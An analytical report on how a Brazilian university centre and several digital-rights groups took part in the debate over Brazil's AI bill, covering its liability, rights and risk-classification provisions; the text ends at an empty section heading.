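# The FGV Center for Technology and Society and Brazilian civil society groups in the debate on AI regulation

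## The organisations, their ties and the AI bill

The Center for Technology and Society (CTS-FGV) is a research centre at the Rio de Janeiro law school of the Getulio Vargas Foundation (FGV), a private Brazilian institution for teaching and research. Since 2003 its researchers have studied how Brazil should govern the internet, personal data and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Brazil has no general AI law, though Congress has had proposals for one since 2019. The main one, Bill 2338/2023 (the AI bill), passed the Senate in December 2024 and awaits a vote in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house.

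CTS-FGV has debated these proposals alongside four other specialist groups: ITS Rio, Data Privacy Brasil, InternetLab and Coding Rights. All four have belonged to a larger network, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (roughly "Rights on the Network Coalition"; the Coalition, or CDR). Some of the people involved once worked in the same office, and some helped write the first draft of the AI bill.

### The six bodies

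CTS-FGV is part of a university, and its work is mostly academic: books, comparative studies of digital law, and written contributions to public consultations. Luca Belli, a professor at the law school, heads it. Much of its recent research compares digital policy in Brazil with that of the other BRICS countries, which include Russia, India, China and South Africa.

The Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) is an independent non-profit founded in 2013. It works on similar legal issues to CTS-FGV, but also runs courses and has built digital tools for public participation.

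Data Privacy Brasil comprises a school that trains data protection professionals and a non-profit research association, Associação Data Privacy Brasil de Pesquisa, which belongs to the Coalition. The association specialises in personal data law, especially the LGPD, Brazil's General Data Protection Law of 2018.

InternetLab is a non-profit research centre for law and technology in São Paulo, founded in 2014 by lawyers trained at the University of São Paulo. It works on freedom of expression, surveillance and online politics. Coding Rights is a feminist organisation that Joana Varon founded in 2015. It combines research and advocacy with art and design, and focuses on gender, race and power in technology more than on legal doctrine.

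The Coalition is a network of organisations and academic groups that, by its own description, work together horizontally. Its members include consumer advocates, community radio stations, hacker spaces and university laboratories, so its statements on AI represent a much wider range of interests than technology law.

### The Marco Civil and the people behind it

Several ties among these groups go back to the Marco Civil da Internet, the 2014 law that sets out the rights of internet users in Brazil. It protects privacy, freedom of expression and net neutrality, the rule that network operators must treat all traffic alike. In 2007, while Congress was debating a cybercrime bill, Ronaldo Lemos, then head of CTS-FGV, argued in the press that Brazil should define civil rights and duties online before it defined crimes. The Ministry of Justice took up the idea in 2009 and opened an online consultation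 with CTS-FGV as its partner. Participants first debated general principles and then commented on a draft. The government sent a bill to Congress in 2011, and President Dilma Rousseff signed the law in April 2014.

It is harder to establish how much of the text came from CTS-FGV. Coalizão Direitos na Rede reported in a July 2023 guide that several scholars of the law's history attribute the initial text to the Ministry of Justice and CTS-FGV collaborators. By this account, the drafters started from the "Decálogo", a set of principles that the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) had adopted by consensus. CGI.br has 21 members, ten from government and eleven from business, civil society and the research community.

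The Coalition wrote the guide to encourage organisations to take part in CGI.br's elections, so it had some reason to stress the committee's role in the law, but no obvious reason to inflate the role of CTS-FGV, which was not on its list of members. The guide also credits activists, deputies and companies with the collective effort that the law required. It seems fair to call CTS-FGV a co-author of the first draft and a partner in the consultation, but not the author of the Marco Civil.

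The team that did this work later split up. Lemos had founded CTS-FGV and led it for its first decade. In 2013 he and two colleagues from the centre, Carlos Affonso Souza and Sérgio Branco, founded ITS Rio. Varon had been a researcher at CTS-FGV before she founded Coding Rights. InternetLab and Data Privacy Brasil have separate origins. These personal ties help to explain why the groups share a vocabulary and a liking for open consultation, but they are poor evidence of what any group thinks about a particular article of the AI bill.

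### Who belongs to the Coalition

The Coalition also grew out of the Marco Civil. Organisations that had campaigned together for the law under the name "Marco Civil Já!" ("Marco Civil Now!") decided to keep cooperating and launched the network in Porto Alegre on 13 July 2016. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Rights in Network Coalition's Declaration* lists what the founders then saw as threats, including mobile plans that favoured some applications over others, bills that came out of a parliamentary inquiry into cybercrime, and a decree on sharing government databases. The list does not include AI. The declaration commits the network to universal internet access, privacy and data protection, freedom of expression, and a strong CGI.br.

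The Coalition came to AI through its work on data protection. It campaigned for the LGPD, Brazil's data protection law, and for the creation of the ANPD, the country's data protection authority, and describes its role in both as fundamental. Later, but before the Senate took up AI, it joined a campaign to ban facial recognition in public security.

The membership of Coalizão Direitos na Rede has changed a good deal during the AI debate. In the July 2023 guide, the coalition said it had 56 member organisations but listed only 55, including ITS Rio, Data Privacy Brasil, InternetLab and Coding Rights. In a new edition of the guide in July 2026, it listed 43 members, including all of these except ITS Rio. CTS-FGV is on neither list.

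ITS Rio's departure was part of a large turnover. Seventeen of the organisations named in 2023 are missing three years later, including the Igarapé Institute, the consumer association PROTESTE and the free software association ASL, while five new ones have joined. The 2026 guide gives no date or reason for any of these exits, and nothing in it suggests that a quarrel over AI caused ITS Rio's.

The two lists also do not show whether CTS-FGV belonged to the Coalition at some other time. The founding declaration, signed in Porto Alegre in 2016, does not help because the 44 names now printed beneath it are not the original list of signatories. They are the 2026 members plus the Brazilian Press Association, and they include Data Privacy Brasil's research association, which did not exist in 2016.

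The lists show which organisations the Coalition could speak for at two dates. In July 2023, two months after the AI bill reached the Senate, its members included ITS Rio. By July 2026, with the bill in the Chamber, ITS Rio was no longer a member. CTS-FGV was not on either list. The Coalition's statements give the network's own position, and each member may have argued something more specific under its own name.

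### How the Senate arrived at its text

The first general AI proposals in Congress date from 2019. That September, Senator Styvenson Valentim introduced Bill 5051/2019, on principles for the use of AI in Brazil. In the Chamber, the deputy Eduardo Bismarck introduced Bill 21/2020 (the 2020 bill), a short text that set out "foundations, principles and guidelines" for developing and applying AI, according to the official summary in Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 21, de 2020*. The Chamber passed it in September 2021, and it had its first reading on the Senate floor in February 2022.

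The Senate did not put that text to a vote. In 2022 it appointed a group of legal experts, the jurists' commission, to draft a replacement for several pending bills, including Valentim's and the 2020 bill. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur, the member responsible for the report. The 18 members included Bruno Bioni, a co-founder of Data Privacy Brasil, and Mariana Valente, then a director of InternetLab. Bioni and Valente sat as individual experts, so the draft is not a position of either organisation, but their organisations later commented on the text they had helped to write.

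Before Congress received the Marco Civil bill, the executive branch and a university centre ran an open consultation. For AI, a commission of lawyers worked inside the Senate instead, and groups with no member on it had to make their case in hearings, written submissions and joint letters.

The commission reported in December 2022. In May 2023 Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced its draft as Bill 2338/2023. Coalizão Direitos na Rede responded that August with a long technical note, *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023). The network presented regulation as a way to open paths for responsible AI use, and warned that without active responsibility from the design stage onwards, AI systems would entrench structural discrimination and racist and colonial outlooks. In the same month the Senate's presidency ordered the bill to proceed jointly with related proposals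 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*). A temporary committee on AI, the CTIA, took charge of them.

The committee's rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, rewrote the text several times. He circulated drafts in April and July 2024. The committee planned to vote in July, but its chair, Senator Carlos Viana, postponed the vote. On 28 November Gomes presented another version, which he described, according to Brasil de Fato, as a balance between fundamental rights and the conditions for technological development. The São Paulo engineers' union (SEESP) noted in its *Nota Legislativa PL 2338 2023* that this version included changes on labour rights, risk reduction and incentives for innovation.

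By then senators had proposed nearly 200 amendments. The committee approved the bill after a deal among the party groups, and the full Senate passed it under an urgency procedure on 10 December 2024, according to Brasil de Fato (2024). The committee's vote was symbolic, so there is no record of how each senator voted. On 10 December the Senate also shelved the 2020 bill as moot.

People have called at least five texts "the AI bill": the original of May 2023, the drafts of April, July and November 2024, and the version that the Senate passed. They differ on points that matter to the groups. For example, the original let the executive branch name the supervising authority, while the Senate's final version gives the coordinating role to the ANPD. Praise or criticism from 2023 may therefore not apply to the 2024 text, even if the organisation never revised its opinion.

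### What the bill contains

The bill's basic design has stayed fairly stable. The original text, Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023), opens with principles such as transparency, the possibility of contesting decisions, traceability and full compensation for damage. It gives rights to people affected by AI systems, including a right to information about the system and, for some decisions, rights to an explanation, to challenge the decision and to human review. The duties of those who develop or use AI increase with the risk. The bill prohibits uses that pose an "excessive risk", with exceptions in some cases. It allows "high-risk" uses with extra duties, including an algorithmic impact assessment, which documents a system's likely effects on rights and the measures taken to limit harm. For oversight, the Senate's version creates a national system of AI regulation and governance (SIA), which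 links the ANPD, as coordinator, to the regulators of sectors such as health or banking. The Senate's version would also require AI developers to pay copyright holders. *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) concentrates on this requirement.

### The bill in the Chamber

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. In April, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, created a special committee through an *Ato da Presidência* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025), with 33 full members plus one seat that rotates among the smaller party groups. The news site Congresso em Foco reported in May that Deputy Luísa Canziani would chair the committee and that Motta had chosen Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the rapporteur of Brazil's tax reform, to write its report. Such committees normally have the equivalent of 40 plenary sessions to finish, though the Chamber can extend the period.

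A year later there was still no final report. In June 2026 Motta ruled out an immediate vote, saying that the text was still being prepared and that progress depended on prior talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The unfinished text was Ribeiro's report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (2026).

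Motta has a practical reason to want a deal first, because the Senate could undo much of what the Chamber rewrites. Under article 65 of the constitution, a bill that the second house amends returns to the first, which decides whether to accept the changes.

The election campaign then delayed the bill. By mid-July the vote had been put off until after the October elections, according to the trade publication Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026), which described companies as facing a regulatory vacuum while they adapted to the electoral court's stricter demands on AI. Ribeiro was still the rapporteur in late August, when PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) covered his campaign. On 1 October the Senate's news service, Senado Notícias, reported in *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação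 da IA é analisada* (2026) that the bill was under discussion in the Chamber with 37 other proposals attached.

On 5 November, after the October elections, Caldero described the bill as still at the Chamber stage, and no vote had been reported by early December 2026. If the Chamber does not act before the newly elected deputies take their seats in February 2027, the groups will have to make their case to a partly new set of legislators.

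## How the groups put their views to Congress

The groups put their views to legislators through public statements, speeches at hearings and written proposals, and two people from the groups helped draft the bill. It is usually possible to find out who took part, but harder to tell whom they were speaking for, and harder still to show that a clause in the bill came from any one of them.

### Objections to the 2020 bill

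The Chamber handled the 2020 bill under an urgency procedure. In 2021 the Coalition issued a public statement against it. *Participação Cidadã e Regulação da Inteligência Artificial* (García and Venturini, 2024) reports that the Coalition criticised the Chamber for giving the public few opportunities to take part. Other civil society groups and academics criticised the bill's content.

CTS-FGV researchers cited the Coalition's statement in their own critique of the bill, so the centre knew that the Coalition was making similar arguments. The citation alone does not show that the two groups worked on their critiques together.

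### Seats on the jurists' commission

After the Senate appointed the jurists' commission in February 2022, more than 50 civil society organisations wrote to the Senate's presidency to complain that the commission included no Black or Indigenous jurists. According to reports from the time, cited by García and Venturini, the commission called public hearings partly to answer such criticism.

Bruno Bioni of Data Privacy Brasil and Mariana Valente of InternetLab sat on the commission as individual experts, but had more influence than ordinary members. After the hearings, the commission split into five subgroups, and Bioni and Valente each coordinated one, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). The subgroups covered principles; rights and governance; risk and impact assessment; innovation; and supervision.

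Their individual contributions still cannot be isolated. The commission's chair, Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, said at the last meeting that members had argued intensely in internal sessions and spoken very little in public ones. The rapporteur, Laura Schertel Mendes, said they had agreed on the text unanimously.

CTS-FGV had no seat on the commission in its own name. The minutes list all members, including Filipe Medon, without affiliations, so his membership is not evidence that the centre had a representative.

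The jurists' commission also invited written comments before it had a draft, and received 102 submissions from civil society, government, universities, companies and individuals. The consultation on the Marco Civil was broader. García and Venturini write that its first round drew more than 800 comments, and that participants then had 45 days to discuss a draft article by article and vote on one another's contributions. Loren Spíndola of the software industry association Abes asked the commission to put its finished report out to consultation too, and Cueva promised to consider it. His summary of the commission's work in December does not mention a consultation on the report.

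### The hearings of 2022

The commission held twelve panels over four days in April and May 2022. ITS Rio, CTS-FGV and the Coalition all spoke on the first morning, 28 April. The official transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), shows that they approached the subject differently.

Fabro Steibel, the executive director of ITS Rio, presented two "axioms" on the first panel as the institute's contribution. The first was that the law should define AI as a broad category and also list the techniques it covers, as the European Commission's draft AI Act did in an annex. The second was that regulation should work on a scale, with prohibited uses at one end, high-risk uses below them, and uses that the state should encourage at the other end. He said Brazil would need to adapt both ideas to its own industry and social conditions. Facial recognition in policing, he argued, was a different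 question in a country with structural racism.

Steibel spent much of his time on harmless uses of AI, such as facial recognition that can identify sick cattle and driverless vehicles that can check whether soil is damp enough for sowing. He warned that if the law attached heavy duties to facial recognition without tying them to a high-risk use, Brazil would buy such technology instead of making it. These examples support his second axiom better than his first, since a list of techniques would not distinguish a camera used to monitor cattle from one used to find suspects.

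Luca Belli spoke on the next panel. The programme listed him under FGV in Rio, but he introduced himself as coordinator of CTS-FGV and drew on CyberBRICS, the centre's project on the BRICS countries. CTS-FGV therefore took part in the hearings through Belli, although he presented research findings and did not announce an institutional position on the bill.

His subject was China, whose system he called highly developed and coordinated, though not necessarily the best. He recommended studying how it combined four things:

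- coordination between government bodies, so that rules for different sectors do not conflict;
- planning, with specific goals for the short, medium and long term;
- experiments, including 23 pilot zones where local governments had tried out policies since 2019;
- investment, with research spending due to grow by at least 7% a year from 2021 to 2025.

Belli mainly argued that a statute changes little by itself. Chinese rules that had taken effect the previous month required providers to explain algorithmic recommendations in general, not only when fundamental rights were at risk. But a developer whose algorithm has 50,000 variables may be unable to explain its results. Belli said the law would be useless unless someone translated the legal duty into technical instructions. In China, a government think tank had built tools for testing and certifying AI systems. Belli thought Brazil would need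 a similar link between legislators and engineers, and a budget for it.

Belli acknowledged that long-term planning is easier in China than in a democracy that changes governments every few years. Part of what he admired therefore depends on a political system that Brazil does not have, though pilot schemes and technical guidance depend on it less.

José Renato Laranjeira followed him. The programme listed him only under Lapin, a research and advocacy group, but he told the commission that he also represented the Coalition. He worried that 120 days was too short for the commission's work. (In July the Senate gave it another 120.) He also called the 2020 bill a deregulation project that would narrow existing rights. Earlier that day, Steibel had described the same bill as very much designed to deal with risk, and feared that this framing left out innovation. Steibel's organization, ITS Rio,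 was a member of the Coalition at the time, so the Coalition's testimony is a poor guide to ITS Rio's views.

The groups came back on later panels. Senado Federal's *Audiências Públicas*, the programme for all four days, includes these speakers:

| Group | Speakers in the programme | Subject of the panel |
|---|---|---|
| ITS Rio | Fabro Steibel | What to regulate |
| ITS Rio | Carlos Affonso Souza (also State University of Rio de Janeiro) | Tools for innovation |
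| CTS-FGV | Luca Belli (as FGV, Rio) | Models of regulation |
| Data Privacy Brasil | Maria Cecilia Oliveira Gomes | Degrees of risk |
| Data Privacy Brasil | Renato Leite Monteiro (also Twitter) | Transparency and human review |
| Data Privacy Brasil | Rafael Zanatta | Supervision |
| Coding Rights | Bianca Kremer (also the university IDP) | Transparency and human review |
| InternetLab | None | – |

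These seven people each filled one of the 63 speaking places. Three had a second affiliation, so their statements may not all reflect the view of one organisation. InternetLab had no speaker, but Valente moderated a panel as a member of the commission. The programme also includes three academics from FGV's schools in São Paulo, who did not represent CTS-FGV.

Parts of the later bill resemble what these speakers asked for. Its risk categories are close to Steibel's scale, but he had taken that scale from the European draft, which the bill's drafters could read directly. The bill also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new technology under supervision. These loosely resemble Belli's pilot zones, but Tainá Junquilho of the University of Brasília had asked for sandboxes by name on the same panel.

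The bill most closely matches the proposal of Laranjeira, who wanted rights that apply to every AI system combined with duties that increase with risk. Mendes described the bill in similar terms at a Senate hearing in October 2023 (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2023). Ivar Hartmann of the university Insper had also told the commission that it need not choose between rights and risk. The hearings may well have encouraged the drafters to combine the two, but no single group can be credited with the result.

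### The Coalition's written submission

On 30 June 2022 the Coalition sent the commission a much fuller statement. Two contacts for its AI working group, Cynthia Picolo and André Fernandes, signed it with the Coalition's executive secretary, Fabricio Solagna. A list of the 51 member organisations follows their names. Like the 2023 list, it includes ITS Rio and the other three specialist groups but not CTS-FGV.

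The submission called for a broad revision of the pending bills to replace general principles with binding duties. It covered transparency, human review, racial bias, civil liability and impact assessments, and it named uses of AI that Brazil should ban. It was less definite about supervision, weighing the cost of creating another authority against the risk that the law would not be enforced.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022) also dealt at length with competition, which gets less attention in accounts of the network's position. Companies can use AI to coordinate prices, and their managers can then claim they knew nothing about it because an algorithm made the decision. The Coalition therefore wanted objective criteria for competition offences involving AI. It asked the commission to keep two clauses that Deputy Luísa Canziani, now chair of the Chamber special committee, had put into the 2020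 bill. One was on free competition and the other on consistency with existing laws.

The other subject was copyright. The 2020 bill allowed developers to train AI on protected texts and databases, as long as this did not affect the owner's normal exploitation of the work. The Coalition wanted to keep this exception, at least for research, development and innovation, and to extend it to other works such as images. It gave the example of an immunologist who had used photographs of a parasite to train an algorithm to recognise it under an ordinary microscope. It argued that having to find and pay the owner of every photograph would probably have made the project unworkable.

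The Senate moved away from this position in its 2024 version, which included payment for copyright holders. In the submission, the Coalition was defending a freedom for developers that the Chamber had already approved, so it did not want stricter rules on every issue.

### The Senate AI committee

On 17 October 2023 the Senate AI committee (CTIA) held a hearing on the jurists' report. All five speakers, Mendes, Bioni, Fabricio da Mota Alves, Juliano Maranhão and Thiago Sombra, had been members of the commission. This time the chair introduced Bioni as founding director of Data Privacy Brasil, although he had helped write the report as an individual.

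Nobody from CTS-FGV spoke that day, but this means little because the event was a presentation by the drafters. The centre may have addressed the committee at another hearing in 2023 or 2024. Mota Alves conceded at the hearing that the jurists had not adopted every interest and view they had heard, and said it was up to Congress to take up the rest.

### Who was heard

García and Venturini studied participation in the jurists' commission. They built a database from the Senate's lists of panels and written submissions, and recorded each contributor's sector and location. Because some non-profits represent companies, they also classified business associations separately from other civil society organisations. They could not test the commission's claim to diversity of race and gender, because the Senate had published no data on either. Jamila Venturini had spoken at one of the hearings for the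 digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales, so she knew the process first-hand but also had a stake in how well it had worked.

*Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025) gives the fullest count for the Chamber. The researchers work for Data Privacy Brasil, which has taken part in the debate, but they present the study as analysis, not as the organisation's position. The Chamber special committee held twelve hearings between May and September 2025, and the researchers analysed all but the first, which dealt only with the committee's work plan. They followed the sessions, summarised what people said, assigned each guest to one of four sectors and, from July, checked their notes against the Chamber's official records.

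The private sector had the largest reported share of participation, at 33.1%, followed by government at 27.7%, civil society at 21.6% and the technical and scientific community at 15%. These figures add up to only 97.4%. The 15% is probably a mistake, because the first three figures are simple averages of the percentages for the eleven hearings, and the same calculation gives about 17.6% for the fourth, which brings the total to 100%. The ranking is the same with either figure.

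These averages also weight every hearing equally, regardless of how many guests it had, so they are not shares of all the people who spoke. Civil society had no guests at four of the eleven hearings: one on competitiveness, two on infrastructure and regulatory sandboxes, and one on AI in public services. Its largest share was 80%, at the second hearing on copyright.

That peak is a poor measure of digital rights groups' influence, because copyright brings in musicians, publishers and other rights holders. Rodrigues and colleagues did not examine whether organisations that appeared as civil society were independent of business. The sector percentages also do not show whether CTS-FGV spoke in the Chamber, since a university centre would fall under the technical and scientific share.

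The researchers also found several ideas that the Senate had not explored in depth, including shared computing facilities for small companies and bioethics committees for AI in health. It is too early to say whether any of these will enter the bill, because the rapporteur's text is still unfinished. In October 2025 the committee moved on to regional seminars, which Canziani said would look at successful uses of AI in Brazil. This format seems less suited to arguing over the wording of a law.

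### Joint documents and their backers

Groups can also put their names to a common text. The backing for four such documents looks like this:

| Document | In whose name | ITS Rio | CTS-FGV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on the 2020 bill, 2021 | The Coalition | No separate signature established | Cited it; no joint authorship established |
| Letter on the jurists' commission, February 2022 | More than 50 civil society organisations | Not established | Not established |
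| Submission to the commission, June 2022 | The Coalition | Named as a member | Not named |
| Technical note on the AI bill, August 2023 | The Coalition | On the July 2023 membership list | Not on that list |

ITS Rio appears in the third and fourth rows only as a member of the network. None of the four rows lists an open letter on the AI bill that organisations signed individually, so the table cannot show whether ITS Rio or CTS-FGV endorsed or declined to endorse one.

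## Rights and risk classification

The AI bill gives a few rights to everyone affected by an AI system, and more to people affected by a high-risk system. A system's risk class therefore determines much of what people can demand from the company or public body that uses it. The groups commented on both rights and risk classification over several years, starting with the 2020 bill.

### CTS-FGV's critique of the 2020 bill

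In *AI Regulation in Brazil*, CTS-FGV researchers Belli, Gaspar and Curzi (2022) compared the ten articles of the 2020 bill, then before the Senate, with the LGPD, which already covers AI systems that process personal data. They found that the bill contradicted the LGPD on discrimination and transparency.

The LGPD forbids processing personal data for unlawful or abusive discriminatory purposes. The 2020 bill referred only to mitigating the possibility of such use, so a developer could have complied by making discrimination less likely. The LGPD also lets people request a review of any fully automated decision that affects their interests, and clear information about the criteria behind it. The 2020 bill would have required information about a system's general criteria only where there was a potentially considerable risk to fundamental rights. Belli and colleagues saw no clear reason for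 this limit.

The bill also made fault the general test for liability, so victims would have had to show that a developer or operator of the system had acted with intent or negligence. Belli and colleagues called this a *probatio diabolica*, the Roman jurists' term for a demand for impossible proof. A victim would have to discover that an AI system was involved, find the failure, work out which company was responsible and connect its conduct to the harm, which most people lack the training to do.

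The text the Chamber passed was less harsh than this suggests. After criticism at public hearings, deputies added strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for consumer relations and public services. Belli and colleagues acknowledged both changes. Hard cases would remain, such as that of a job applicant wrongly rejected by a private employer's software.

The researchers favored fault-based liability for some systems over strict liability for all. They proposed several liability regimes that would take account of the use, its risk, the system's autonomy, each company's role and the user's vulnerability. They were also wary of heavy duties that ignored risk. They thought the requirement in Senator Valentim's Bill 5051/2019 to subordinate every automated decision to a human one could be needlessly burdensome.

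Belli and colleagues related this to the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, lawmakers know too little about its effects to regulate it well. By the time they know more, it is too widespread to change easily. They argued that Brazil faced both problems, because it was legislating early, with little effort to learn about AI's effects, and the resulting law would probably change very little.

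### Liability and rights in the AI bill

The Coalition made a similar criticism of the 2020 bill's liability rule in an August 2023 technical note, which Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023) of the research group Lapin wrote. By then the Senate had the original AI bill, which linked liability to risk. Suppliers and operators of high-risk or excessive-risk systems would be liable for harm without proof of fault. For other systems, the law would presume fault unless the company showed that it had not been negligent.

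Azevedo and colleagues called this an advance but had doubts. Fault remained the general rule, with strict liability as the exception. Each company would also pay only for its share of the harm, which victims might struggle to prove when several firms had contributed to a system. Azevedo and colleagues questioned whether Brazil needed a new rule, since its Civil Code already imposes strict liability on inherently risky activities.

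The two-level rule resembles the graded system that the CTS-FGV researchers wanted, but their article predates the AI bill, so it cannot count as support for the bill.

The original bill gave rights, including explanation and challenge, to people affected by any AI system. Azevedo and colleagues welcomed this breadth but noticed that the article on information referred only to people who contract or use a system. This left out passers-by whose faces are scanned by a camera and people whose credit profiles are assessed by a bank. The Coalition wanted the article to cover them too.

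The Senate later divided the list of rights by risk level. Its text gives people affected by any AI system the right to know that they are interacting with AI, the right to privacy and the right to non-discrimination. Only those affected by a high-risk system can demand an explanation, contest the result or have a person review it.

On 3 December 2024, shortly before the vote, Data Privacy Brasil backed the Senate's draft of 28 November in its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024). It supported the draft as an attempt to balance innovation with fundamental rights, despite what it called setbacks for workers' rights and for the protection against automation that the constitution promises them.

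Data Privacy Brasil endorsed a particular draft and warned that industry was trying to remove several provisions, including one that treated some recommendation algorithms as high-risk. By 2025 the Coalition was asking the Chamber to put such systems back on the high-risk list, so the Senate must have removed them from the list after that draft.

In 2025 Coalizão Direitos na Rede sent the Chamber special committee a series of short briefings, *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* ("Knowledge Pills on AI"). In the briefing on rights, the coalition accepted that rights should vary with risk but asked for a higher minimum. Everyone would have a right to human review, to information about a system's capabilities and limits, and to refuse the use of their data for training AI. The extra rights for high-risk systems would also apply to any other system once someone had shown that it was dangerous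 or had caused harm.

Under this last proposal, a person would have to show danger or harm before getting an explanation, but may need the explanation to show that a system caused harm. A general right to human review would reduce this problem but not remove it. The CTS-FGV researchers had found a similar problem in the 2020 bill.

The Coalition was even stricter about human supervision. The Senate's text exempts high-risk systems from supervision where it is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, provided that the operator takes effective alternative measures. The Coalition wanted to keep systems that qualify for this exemption off the market. This would close a loophole, but it could also block a useful system just because supervising it takes too much effort.

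Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (September 2025) also proposed a right to object to the use of personal data for training AI. The LGPD already has a right of objection, but the organisation considered it ineffective against companies such as X, LinkedIn and Meta, which had begun to use people's data for AI by default.

It proposed two more rights that went beyond the Coalition's briefing. One would protect people from abusive manipulation, including by chatbots that flatter their users or imitate a human relationship. The other would let affected people take part in algorithmic impact assessments, if necessary through civil society organisations.

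### How the bill sorts AI uses

Under the Senate's text, the developer or operator makes the first judgement about a system's risk. A preliminary assessment before putting the system into use is optional, but the text treats it as good practice and offers some benefits for carrying it out.

Article 13 of the bill lists the prohibited uses, and article 14 lists the high-risk ones, including some in education, employment, health and justice. All other uses fall into a residual group with lighter duties. Sector regulators can specify which applications in their field count as high-risk. New classifications require public participation and a regulatory impact study.

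High-risk systems need human supervision and an algorithmic impact assessment. Data Privacy Brasil objected that each sector regulator would set its own procedure for the assessment, so companies in one sector might have to carry one out years before those in another. It wanted the law to require at least four steps: preparation, risk identification, risk reduction, and monitoring.

In its briefing on risk, the Coalition kept this general design and proposed changes to nearly every part of it. The main requests in Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* were to:

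- make the preliminary assessment compulsory, with a simpler version for small firms;
- prohibit certain harmful systems whether or not their makers intended the harm;
- prohibit emotion recognition in public or semi-open places, except in supervised therapy with the patient's consent;
- prohibit the prediction of crimes from personal profiles;
- return credit scoring and large-scale content recommendation to the high-risk list.

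The Senate's text prohibits systems "with the purpose of" enabling child sexual abuse material. This is a real flaw, because a developer could argue that its image generator had another purpose. The Coalition's wording would address this by covering any system that makes such material possible. Read literally, that could include a general image generator with strong safeguards, so the clause would probably need a test of what the developer could reasonably have prevented.

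The Senate's rules on crime prediction are also hard to follow. Article 13 prohibits assessing a person's traits or past behaviour to estimate the risk of an offence. Article 14 classifies some predictions of offences from personal profiles as high-risk, which implies that authorities may use them. Moving these predictions to the prohibited list, as the Coalition asked, would at least remove the overlap.

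### Who should set the risk classes

The sharpest disagreement between ITS Rio and the Coalition came in May 2024, when both wrote to Senator Eduardo Gomes about his April draft. On 8 May, ITS Rio's *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024) recommended abandoning risk classes fixed in advance. Each sector would instead review its uses of AI regularly and set risk levels and duties based on evidence. If Congress still wanted its own lists of prohibited and high-risk uses, the note said, it should first study how likely and serious the harms were.

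The next day, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and five other signatories asked for nearly the opposite in a joint letter. The April draft gave the national AI system, the SIA, the task of regulating high-risk systems according to criteria in the law. The signatories wanted to keep those criteria but have Congress name the high-risk uses from the start.

ITS Rio still supported the graded approach to risk that Fabro Steibel had presented to the jurists' commission, but it did not want Congress to set the levels. It argued that lawmakers could not foresee how people would understand AI even in the near future, and that successive drafts had made the risk classes more fragmented.

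Flexible risk classes can follow the technology more closely, but people would have no high-risk protections in a field until its regulator acted. A list in the law would protect them sooner, though some of its classifications would be bad.

Both groups also worried that large companies would buy up small ones, but they drew opposite conclusions. ITS Rio thought that costly duties would push start-ups to sell to firms that could afford to comply. Coalizão Direitos na Rede wanted small firms to meet the full high-risk duties, because large companies might otherwise leave risky development to exempt start-ups and buy them afterwards. Neither group offered evidence of how often such acquisitions would happen in Brazil.

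### ITS Rio's study of 110 AI systems

ITS Rio later tested the bill's risk classes on real products in *100 IA*, which must date from after the September 2024 report it cites. Researchers collected 110 uses of AI in Brazil by asking organisations in different sectors, with help from the Brazilian AI association ABRIA, and by searching national periodicals. They recorded what each system did, where it came from and which sector it served, then compared it with the Senate draft of 7 June 2024.

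Health accounted for 42% of the sample, agribusiness for 25%, education for 16%, and finance, law and other fields for the rest. The researchers considered 38 systems, or 35%, potentially high-risk. Of these, 17 were in health, five in education, four in the administration of justice and 12 in five other categories. Five of the bill's 13 high-risk categories, including critical infrastructure and autonomous vehicles, had no examples.

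The other 72 systems, or 65%, would presumably fall into the residual group. ITS Rio described several unclear cases, such as software that personalises teaching or manages school administration, but did not count them separately.

ITS Rio's main example of unclear wording comes from medicine. It argued that a system that calculates a cancer patient's radiation dose and one that helps doctors keep up with research could both count as aids to diagnosis and medical procedures, although their risks are very different. But the clause it quotes applies only where there is a relevant risk to people's physical and mental integrity. That condition should separate the two systems in most cases, though a regulator would still have to decide what "relevant" means.

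ITS Rio concluded that the bill could place an exceptional burden on Brazilian companies. It compared its own figure of 35% with 18% in a European study, but the two figures measure different things. The European study, appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), classified more than 100 systems under the drafts of the EU law then in negotiation. It found 18% clearly high-risk, 42% low-risk and 40% unclear, so the high-risk share could be anywhere from 18% to 58%.

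ITS Rio's 35% covers systems that are *potentially* high-risk, so it is better compared with the whole European range, which it falls well inside. The European sample covered business functions such as marketing and human resources, while ITS Rio's had many medical systems. ITS Rio warned that its sample does not represent the Brazilian market.

A later German study, appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, also found a share higher than 18%. Researchers tried to classify 628 AI start-ups by their riskiest use. Of the 559 they could classify, they rated 142 (25.4%) as high-risk. Counting companies by their riskiest use tends to raise the share, so this is not a direct comparison either.

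ITS Rio's study gives good reasons to clarify the categories for health and education, but it does not show that the bill would classify a larger share of AI systems as high-risk in Brazil than European law does in Europe.

### Facial recognition

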